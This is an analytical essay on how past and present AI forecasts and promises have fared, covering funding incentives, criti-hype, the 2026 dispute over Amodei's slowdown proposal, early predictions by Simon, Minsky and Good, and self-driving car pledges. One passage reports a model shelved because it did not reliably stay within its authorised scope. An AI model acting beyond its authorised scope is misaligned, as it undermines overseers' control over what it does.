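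Someone else would have drawn up a different list. Matthews doesn't mention Yudkowsky, who was warning about AI long before 2015. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody in the early 2000s could reasonably have been very confident of a "fast take-off", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, because the arguments for it had significant gaps. Matthews discloses that he works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which produced a forecasting model that gave an estimate in the 2050s. A reader on Astral Codex Ten objected that a reasonable variant of the model could have produced an earlier date. When a group's forecasts range from the next few years to the 2050s, someone in it will probably turn out to be right whatever happens. Matthews does concede that the predictions of one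 earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, went badly. Testing his claim properly would require listing everyone who took AI risk seriously in 2015, and what each of them predicted, before checking any results.

Matthews's argument is also in tension with the first one. If direct evidence makes a speaker's record unimportant, that applies to good records too, so nobody can consistently dismiss the field's old failures while citing its recent successes. But Matthews mostly judges people by their own forecasts, whereas critics often judge living researchers by what others said in the 1960s, and a person's own record is better evidence about that person. His conclusion is fairly modest. In 2015 he would have dismissed outright a prediction that AI will make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year, and he now responds to such predictions with extreme scepticism.

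## Whether money and publicity explain the claims, past and present

Mitchell blames the failed forecasts on faulty reasoning, and people who expect AGI soon reply that they now have better evidence. Both treat claims about AI as predictions, but other critics see them mainly as attempts to raise money and attract attention. These critics argue that promoters overclaim because funders, customers and journalists reward it, and that this explains the promises of the 1960s and 1980s as well as present talk of AGI. Some extend the explanation to warnings that AI could kill everyone.

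Funding can skew public forecasts toward optimism even when every researcher is honest. Suppose ten researchers disagree about how soon their machines will be useful, with guesses from three years to fifty, and a funder backs the two most hopeful. Those two can hire staff, publish more and talk to reporters, so the public mostly hears that useful machines are three to five years away. The early record may be skewed for a related reason. Most early publications on AI gave no forecast, and Muehlhauser raises the possibility that researchers who doubted progress would be fast had less reason to write about it.

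### Funding in the 1960s and 1980s

The best evidence from the past is an admission by Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory. Winston told Fortune magazine in 1982, in a remark Muehlhauser quotes, that when money for AI was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Competition for grants could easily have this effect. A laboratory that promises only what it can deliver loses the grant to one that promises more, and the winner then has to promise something bigger to get the grant renewed. Winston feared that the new fad for AI would create "romantic expectations" and end in disappointment again.

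Rivalry between countries also brought in money. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and Britain, following the Alvey report, restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill. AI was only one part of the Japanese and American efforts, which also covered chip design. But researchers elsewhere gained from Japan's promise years before anyone could know whether the Japanese machines would work. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme dates from the same years. When an agency funds a ten-year plan, applicants have a reason to say that ten years will be enough.

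Incentives explain the hype of the 1980s well, because most of it was about products for sale. They explain the claims of the 1960s less well, because ARPA's money came so easily that the field's founders didn't need to exaggerate to keep their laboratories open. When money became scarcer after about 1973, few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Predictions of AGI should have become bolder then if scarce funding had been driving them. Winston may have been thinking of smaller claims about what particular programs would soon do.

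Generous funders can also reward bold predictions. But many of the founders believed that chess held the key to human thought, and someone who believed that and watched programs learn to play would predict AGI even without a financial incentive.

### Selling AGI

The sums are much larger now. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest funding round by any private technology start-up (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*).

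Ordinary hype doesn't last long, because a product is due at some point and people can see whether it works. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. Hardly anything that happens now can prove such a promise false, so investors can keep funding it. Venture capitalists look for young companies that might grow enormously, and Belsunces Gonçalves says they explicitly encourage founders to overpromise.

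Loose definitions also make it easier to overpromise. AGI has no agreed meaning, whereas someone who promises insulin has to produce insulin. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly settled on a financial definition of AGI, based on at least $100 billion in profits. Dates can be just as vague. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of reaching superintelligence in "a few thousand days", which could mean eight years or sixteen.

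Some forecasts don't fit this description. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and people will soon be able to check whether it has arrived. Belsunces Gonçalves also asserts that changes in predicted dates often reflect funding cycles, but doesn't compare the dates of the forecasts with those of the funding rounds. Making that comparison would be a proper test, as would comparing forecasters who own shares in AI companies with equally well-informed ones who don't.

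The theory also fits too many opposing claims. It covers predictions that AGI is near and predictions that it is distant, promises of paradise and warnings of extinction, and both Altman's testimony to the US Senate about AI's dangers and the investor Marc Andreessen's attacks on regulation. If a theory would have fitted the opposite statements equally well, the statements people actually made give it little support. Belsunces Gonçalves also concedes that measured gains from scaling, followed by the success of ChatGPT, strengthened belief in AGI, so people had a reason to believe in it besides the money.

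### Danger as advertising

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that can't do what their makers claim, gives an example. In 2021 the American senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. A law based on that fear would do nothing for people the software misjudges in job interviews or criminal investigations. It would also support the makers' claim that the software can read emotions at all, which would help them sell it.

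A critic with no product to sell can therefore still help people who are selling AI. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly argues that news articles, viral posts and endorsements create the hype they appear to report.

But Merkley's warning counts as criti-hype only because the software doesn't work as advertised. If it did, his warning would be ordinary criticism. Anyone who calls extinction warnings criti-hype is likewise assuming that AI can't become powerful enough to cause extinction, which is what the two sides disagree about.

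The linguist Emily Bender, who published *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna in 2025, complains in *Prospect* that reporters treat people in the industry as authorities whether they promise wonders or predict disaster, but ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that rules written for "a future fantasy" would leave the industry's present power alone. That would be a bad result even if the warnings were sincere.

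The dispute became much louder in September 2026. Coxon had written in his resignation post that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of AI development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him. The next day Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, called the proposal "self-serving". Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es ‘pura exageración y palabrería’* and Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;* list his four reasons:

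- language models will never become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down;
- competitors are catching up, and a slowdown protects the companies already in front;
- companies preparing to sell shares to the public need hype, and "we're so good it could be dangerous" is hype;
- a deliberate slowdown would disguise a slowdown in growth that the companies can't control.

The first of these is about the technology, and if Burry is right about it, the danger from language models is much smaller, whatever anyone's motives are. The other three are about motives, and all three could be true even if the companies are right about the danger.

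The timing gives Burry's suspicion some support, since Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June. But on the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI announced that it would not go public in 2026, and Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" to do so because of safety. Burry's third reason explains why a company would talk about danger before a share sale, and his fourth explains why it would do so while postponing one, so together they fit almost any timetable.

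Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes a milder claim in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks can be real but argues that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". Companies with enormous valuations need a technology powerful enough to justify them, and a warning that AI could wipe out civilisation implies that it can also handle routine work such as answering email.

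His own research does not fit this well. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The advertisers suggest using AI to organise a book club or write a eulogy. If danger sold AI to the public, advertisers would probably use it. Serazio could answer that the warnings are aimed at investors, who are buying a stake in the company rather than its product.

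Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, replies that the warnings are terrible marketing. AI is already unpopular in the United States, and politicians were using the researchers' statements to call for hearings and pauses when the companies needed to grow fast. This shows that the warnings could hurt sales, but they could still have been meant as marketing, because companies sometimes misjudge how their advertising will be received.

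Makers of other dangerous products have not usually advertised the dangers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that tobacco companies learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer, then funded campaigns of denial for decades. The makers of the painkiller OxyContin knew that it was addictive and kept promoting it aggressively. By that standard, an AI company that advertises its product's dangers is behaving oddly. But the cases differ in a way that favours Serazio. Lung cancer is not evidence that cigarettes do anything well, whereas a machine would have to be extremely capable to kill everyone.

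### How much a self-interested claim is worth

Suppose the critics are right that AI companies would overclaim whatever the truth was. A woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 4. Then the head of an AI company announces that it is near. She thinks he would be 90 per cent likely to say this if AGI were near and 80 per cent likely if it weren't, since the announcement brings in money either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. Multiplying her odds by this ratio gives 1.125 to 4, a chance of about 22 per cent.

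So she should more or less ignore him, as the customer ignored the builder's promise. His announcement would be evidence against AGI being near only if he were more likely to make it when AGI is not near. That is possible, since a company with a real breakthrough might keep quiet to avoid alerting its rivals, while one without results might have only promises to offer investors. Winston's remark also suggests that people in AI exaggerated more when times were hard. But even if she swaps the two probabilities, her estimate falls only from 20 to about 18 per cent.

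Exposing a motive can still lower a person's estimate a great deal if she had trusted the claim. Suppose the woman had thought the executive four times as likely to say that AGI was near if it was true as if it was false. Her odds would have risen to 4 to 4, or 50 per cent. When she learns about his financial interest, she should drop back to 22 per cent. The drop only removes evidence that she should never have counted, although it feels like discovering evidence against AGI being near.

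His silence would have been stronger evidence than his claim. On the same figures, he stays silent 10 per cent of the time if AGI is near and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of one half would bring her estimate down to 11 per cent.

Agreement among ten executives doesn't help her much either, because they have the same motive and follow one another's announcements. She learns almost nothing from the tenth statement. If the statements were independent, ten ratios of 1.125 would multiply to about 3.2 and raise her estimate to 45 per cent.

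The same reasoning applies to warnings of extinction, though the starting estimate is different. If a company would issue these warnings whether or not its models were dangerous, they are poor evidence of either danger or safety.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

A warning is better evidence if the speaker loses something by giving it, because people rarely make sacrifices to say things they don't believe. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about AI's dangers. Coxon gave up his job, and NDTV reported in September 2026 that he left before his equity vested, when the shares were not yet fully his. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

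Shelving a model costs a company sales, so it is fairly good evidence that the company found a problem with that model, but much weaker evidence about human extinction. A resignation shows that the person is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and how much others should learn from their belief depends on what they knew. Ball thought Coxon's inside knowledge added nothing.

If resignations like Coxon's were twice as likely when AGI is near as when it isn't, one of them would raise an estimate of the chance that AGI is near from 20 per cent to 33 per cent. The true increase may be smaller, because AI companies employ thousands of people, and some of them would probably resign in alarm even if AGI were far off. Leaving can also bring rewards, such as the podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that lobby against AI that Big Technology mentions, though it adds that these don't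 make the warnings false.

Anthropic's prospectus is a harder case. According to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in it that its AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. Telling investors this just before asking for their money seems to go against the company's financial interest. But investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have a reason to list every risk they can think of.

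In the 1980s, most of the insiders who spoke against their own interest were sceptics. Minsky and Schank had made their careers in AI and stood to gain from the boom, yet they told Fortune in 1984 that expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers had got cheaper. Winston also spoke against his own interest when he warned of another disappointment. All three were right about the expert-systems market, which is some reason to listen when insiders say things their employers or funders would rather not hear.

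Another way to check whether money explains the warnings is to look at those from people with nothing to sell. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI's plans to sell shares can't explain his book. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* similarly points out that Anthropic had talked about catastrophic risks for years before the argument of September 2026. Few of these people have no stake at all, however. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that Musk has generously funded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Money may help explain why so many people hear the warnings now, although it doesn't explain why they began.

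Critics also reply that a company can profit from warning about its own product. It may lose some sales by calling the product dangerous but gain much more if the government writes rules that keep competitors out. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that antitrust law shouldn't let large AI companies coordinate in ways that shut out cheaper rivals. Belsunces Gonçalves gives an example outside regulation, that Altman has warned of AI's dangers while backing Worldcoin, a venture that offers identity checks for a world full of AI.

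This is a better reason to examine the companies' proposals than to dismiss their claims about the danger. Amodei's plan included deeper access for independent evaluators, coordination between AI companies, and international agreements. Outside evaluators burden the company that lets them in and might find something embarrassing. Bedoya's worry applies to coordination, because the leading companies could agree on a pace that suits them.

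Opponents of a slowdown also have financial interests. Jensen Huang, who opposed the idea, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use for training. Andreessen, who invests in technology companies, has written that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder". Much of what these men say about regulation is predictable from how they make their money, so it is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

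### The rewards of scepticism

Sceptics can profit too, though usually by much less. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that systematically develops the case against existential risk. Critics have mostly made it in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, where a confident dismissal probably attracts more readers than a careful one. Bender's complaint about the sceptics box suggests this attention is limited, and no critic has been offered anything like $40 billion. Critics are freer to say what they think when they have less to gain, but they can still be wrong.

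Burry had much more at stake than most critics. In November 2025 his fund disclosed put options on about five million shares of the software company Palantir and one million shares of Nvidia. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when the shares fall. *Michael Burry, of “Big Short” fame, discloses options bets against Nvidia* (Rim) puts the value of the underlying shares at $912 million for Palantir and $187 million for Nvidia, but the filing doesn't disclose what Burry paid for the options. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who also had an interest in the company's share price, told CNBC that Burry was betting against AI itself and called his choice of companies "super weird" (Fortune, 2025).

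Burry closed the fund in 2025 and now sells his opinions directly. In *MEGA Trading Post/Short Thoughts Mash-Up June 2, 2026*, Burry (2026) offered paying subscribers his trades and his philosophy of short selling, which means betting that prices will fall. By October he was saying that stock markets should "tank hard" to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from going public. Rim notes that Burry has predicted several crashes since 2008 that turned out less spectacular than he expected.

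Burry would lose money on his options if he was wrong, so buying them showed that he believed the shares were overpriced. Once he owned them, he also had a financial motive to persuade other people of it. But the bet was about two share prices, which could fall because investors had paid too much for a technology that works. Even a winning bet would therefore have been little evidence of whether AGI was near.

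## What the early predictions said and how they fared

People in AI had a motive to exaggerate, but that doesn't show how often they did. The usual evidence that they kept promising human-level machines is a handful of quotations from Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky. Muehlhauser found the original sources and read the quotations in context.

| Who and when | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
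| Simon, 1957 | Within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and write music that critics valued. "In a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people do. | Chess took until 1997. The general claim had no date. |
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989), if anyone built one within a century | Missed |
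| Simon, 1960 | Machines would be capable within 20 years of "any work that a man can do" | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 without seeing it, but "may" commits him to little |
| Good, 1962 | Intelligent machines would set off an explosive growth of science in 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Somebody would more probably than not build a machine far cleverer than any person by 2000 | Nobody did, though he claimed only better than even odds |
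| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating AI | Missed, if a generation is about 30 years |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |

Half of these predictions are Good's. In 1959 his central date for the machine was 1979, and by 1970 he had moved it to 1994. He offered the 1978 date "for what it is worth". Because these are one man's changing estimates, counting him four times would exaggerate how many people were wrong.

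Old forecasts are also hard to score. In a review of long-range forecasting, Open Philanthropy notes that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. This matters because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90. The wording is often vague too. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts.

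### Simon, Minsky and *Life* magazine

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon's 1960 forecast was about AGI. Simon went on to list the work in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services.

This is a weak reason for doubt, because comparative advantage is about what is profitable. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, since every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Simon himself distinguished between what machines could do "technologically" and what people would do "economically", so he could expect people to go on driving bulldozers and still believe that machines would be able to drive them. In bolder lines from 1960, which Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, Simon expected machines that could take over "any and all human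 functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years, and thought the brain's problem-solving abilities would have a mechanical equivalent within a decade. It seems fair to count this as a failed AGI forecast.

The popular version still exaggerates Simon's prediction because it leaves out what he said about jobs. He expected people to keep working, with more in manual jobs and fewer as scientists and executives. Haigh also overstates the prediction in his last column for Communications of the ACM, where he writes that Simon predicted "general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade". In the lines Haigh had quoted earlier, Simon predicted only that machines would match people.

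The 1970 *Life* article is a much worse source. In it, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising average human intelligence within eight years, and reported that other researchers commonly said "give us 15 years". Minsky called his quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described things he never saw. Darrach also misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that Shakey could explore the moon by itself for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor.

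Without the quotation, there is no 1978 deadline, but Minsky still wasn't cautious, because he did write the 1967 sentence. He later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, when it was much easier to make a modest prediction.

### What other researchers expected

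Many people at the time were unimpressed. At the 1961 panel where Shannon spoke, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce said he was "not at all converted". When Minsky bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Two years later Shannon wrote that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

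Most early publications on AI gave no forecast, so it is hard to tell from them whether Minsky or Pierce was more typical. The best evidence is a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which Michie (1973), who ran the AI department at Edinburgh, reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Of those who answered, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that (the figures sum to 101 because of rounding).

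By 1972, a year before the Lighthill report, nearly three-quarters of these researchers put human-level AI more than 20 years away. Grace (2015) observes in *Michie and overoptimism* that their median answer of 50 years was longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. She adds that the form seems to have offered only five choices, so some people who chose 50 years may have had 35 in mind.

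The 50-year deadline passed in 2022 without such a machine, so about 59 per cent of those who answered were too optimistic. But most of them were wrong by far less than Simon, and the most common answer turned out to be correct.

The survey also asked whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that about half of respondents called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Since so few expected human-level machines soon, some of those who worried about a takeover must have thought it was decades away. Michie said little about how the poll worked, and nobody seems to have asked respondents how sure they were.

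### After 1973

Predictions of AGI became rare after about 1973, and Muehlhauser thinks many researchers had learned from the earlier failures. Haigh finds that the Turing test and the dream of human-like machines also disappeared from textbooks. Patrick Winston opened his 1977 textbook by saying that AI's central goals were to make computers more useful and to understand the principles behind intelligence.

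The funding cuts of those years, which people often take as the verdict on the early forecasts, also had other causes. According to Haigh, the British research council commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. In the United States, Congress worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over university research. In 1973 it barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military use, so a laboratory could lose its grant regardless of what its director had promised.

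Haigh disputes the idea of a "first AI winter" partly because SIGART, the AI interest group, grew after 1973. Its membership increased more than fivefold between 1969 and 1978, while the Association for Computing Machinery as a whole grew by less than half. Haigh also cites Google's collection of books, where the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s after stalling in the mid-1960s, which histories usually call a golden age. On this evidence, a critic who counts two general collapses of interest in AI should probably count one.

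AGI forecasts also remained rare during the boom of the 1980s. A 1982 Fortune article opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether a breakthrough was near, but the rest described how hard researchers found it to make even simple programs work. Muehlhauser guesses that the opening was just a hook. He knew of three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, all by either the roboticist Hans Moravec or the AI researcher David Waltz.

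### Ninety-five dated forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the largest attempt to treat old forecasts as data. It uses 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong converted each to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they named a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year.

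The forecasts varied widely, with gaps of fifty years common. More than a third (34 of 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to attract interest but far enough away that they may have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

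Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the data never recorded who was an expert. The column they apparently used showed whether a forecast relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

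Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by the work they actually did. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54 per cent of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. The groups appear to differ, although some contained very few people. After the correction, every group except "everyone else" still tended to choose a date about 20 years off.

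That tendency is weak evidence that AGI has been 20 years away in every decade, though it is often taken as proof. People made most of the forecasts within 20 years of one another, and the median answer in the 1972 survey was 50 years. Part of the clustering probably comes from who chooses to publish. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection, finds that public statements give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimists are more likely to become AI experts.

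Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 forecasts had already failed, and that the time between forecast and predicted date was distributed in much the same way for these as for the rest. They took this as a hint that newer forecasts contained the same errors. But a forecast made in 1970 could fail by 2012 only if its predicted date was less than 42 years away, so the failed forecasts were bound to be fairly short-range.

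Two years later, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) added case studies of well-known forecasts in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that models do better than expert judgement, and that all AI predictions need more uncertainty. For dates, they used the same collection of predictions as the earlier study, so the paper isn't independent confirmation that experts forecast AGI badly.

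Their advice to be more uncertain holds up better than their comparison of experts with amateurs, because it doesn't depend on the misread column. When forecasts are fifty years apart, most of them must be wrong by many years. People also become good at judgements when they soon find out whether they were right, and hardly anyone who forecasts AGI finds out soon. Someone who thought AGI was 20 years away and takes this advice should give more weight to both earlier and later dates, such as 5 years and 60 years.

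### How many failures there were

The 95 forecasts were not all independent. AI Impacts removed duplicates, surveys entered as one person's prediction, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. It then added a few missing forecasts and ended up with 65. The original collection had included the 1972 survey twice by accident, so the survey's 63 answers counted as only two predictions. The collection had just eleven other predictions from before 1980.

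Muehlhauser sorted the remaining 65 forecasts into groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser counts 29 "other" forecasts, which would make 75 in all. The 29 should presumably be 19, since the three named groups add up to 46, which is about 70 per cent of 65, the share he states.

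The people who searched for forecasts for MIRI also knew some of these groups well. Kruel published most of his interviews on LessWrong, a site MIRI had created, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was active on one of the futurists' lists. Searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

The early optimism was probably still real. AI Impacts found that all six of the pre-1980 forecasts it collected predicted AGI sooner than the typical 30 years away. If each forecast had been equally likely to fall above or below 30 years, the chance of all six falling below would be 1 in 64.

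But 15 is too high a count of failures, because it comes from the list before anyone had removed the repeats. Muehlhauser quotes only three early researchers whose own words plainly contain a failed AGI forecast: Simon, Minsky and Good. McCarthy may be a fourth. Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, but that is a secondhand account from 25 years later. Simon and Minsky weren't very independent of each other, since they belonged to the same small community and Minsky cited Simon's agreement in 1961 to support his own view. Good reasoned differently, arguing that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could go on to build one like a human baby and educate it.

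The 1972 survey adds about 17 people who predicted AGI within 20 years. They answered the same question in the same year with much the same information, so their forecasts are closer to one independent failure than to 17. Allowing for one or two forecasts from later decades, there are perhaps three to five independent failed forecasts of AGI up to 2012, nearly all made between 1957 and 1972.

The number of independent failures affects how likely the next forecast is to succeed. Under a rough rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is 1 in *n* + 2. Fifteen independent failures would give the next forecast a chance of about 6 per cent, and four would give it about 17 per cent. But the rule assumes that every forecast is equally likely to succeed, and a guess from 1962 was hardly as likely to succeed as one from 2012, so neither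 figure is worth much as an estimate of when AGI will come.

A critic can fairly answer that these few failures came from some of the most respected people in the field, including Simon and Minsky, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. But Shannon was at least as eminent, and he was cautious, so an outsider in 1961 couldn't have chosen between them by reputation and would have had to study the subject. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of reading and conversation, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after 40.

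## How promises and forecasts of the last decade fared

Since about 2015, people have made many more checkable claims about AI than Simon, Minsky and Good did. Companies have promised products by particular years and have mostly delivered them late or not at all. Forecasters have predicted how well AI systems would do on particular tests, and the systems have often done better than expected. Hardly any of these claims were about AGI, so what they imply for AGI depends on why the two records differ.

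### Self-driving cars

Two typical pledges appear in Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* ("We studied 914 AI companies and came to a new understanding of bubbles", 2026), a Chinese data study. In 2016 Ford said it would bring out a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which had been developing self-driving technology for them. In 2017 General Motors said it would run driverless taxis in several cities in 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise didn't start charging for rides until June 2022, and then only in San Francisco. GM suspended Cruise in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and shut the company down a year later.

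Ford and GM weren't unusual. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a 2017 list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars by major executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none has come true, even late.

That count depends on a strict definition. In 2017 people took "self-driving" to mean that a car needed no human help. By the end of 2025 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was carrying passengers in five American cities without a driver, but its cars still sent requests for advice to remote staff when they got stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco that December, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and many sent requests for a human to confirm what to do. The staff couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Because the cars still depend on people, Brooks holds that nobody has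 yet delivered what the executives promised. A passenger might reasonably answer that the promised taxis do exist, although they came years late and operate in only a few places.

Robotaxi companies also differ in how reliably they keep their promises. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that its Austin fleet would grow from about 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling it to about 60, and a Tesla employee still rode in the front of each car. Waymo had promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. A single estimate of how often robotaxi promises are kept would therefore be too high for Tesla or too low for Waymo.

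According to Huxiu, funding for self-driving companies fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Waymo raised 68 per cent of the field's total funding from 2024 to 2026.

### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a set of predictions with dates attached, and he hasn't changed their wording since. Many readers thought he was very pessimistic at the time, but he now thinks he was, overall, a little too optimistic. For example, he predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5 per cent.

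The format of Brooks's predictions favours him, though. In most of them he states that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, which counts as correct even if it never happens. Only one of his 18 predictions about cars and transport also has a latest date. He predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from the summer of 2026, he admits that this prediction is in "grave danger". Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside everything would have a nearly perfect score so far. The scorecard is strong evidence that the executives were wrong, but much weaker evidence that Brooks knows when things will happen.

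He also grades himself generously in places. He had predicted that no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". Because remote staff help the cars, he put the prediction in a category called "hemming and hawing" instead of counting it as a miss. He had also predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that next big thing, although he explains in the same scorecard that they are deep-learning networks. He says he had no idea it would be language models.

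His clearest surprise was the success of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. This doesn't appear as a miss in his tables because he hadn't predicted anything specific about the Falcon 9.

### A count of 239 promises

The Chinese media outlet Dongcha Beating compiled Huxiu's study of 239 public predictions and promises with a target year, going back to Simon and Newell's 1958 claim about chess. The outlet judged that 13 had been fulfilled on time, 5 late and 17 in part, and that 89 were still unfulfilled.

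The reported on-time rate is about 10 per cent, or 13 of the 124 promises with a stated outcome. The other 115 promises have no stated outcome, and many of them presumably aren't due yet.

The study also offers a rule of thumb that something an AI company promises in three years will probably take ten or more. The evidence for this is thin. The five promises that were kept late took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as promised. For the 89 unmet promises, the median wait so far is 3.7 times the promised time, but that figure depends heavily on how old the promises are. For a two-year promise made in 2018, the wait was 4 times the promised time by 2026, and it will be 5 times by 2028 if the promise is still unmet.

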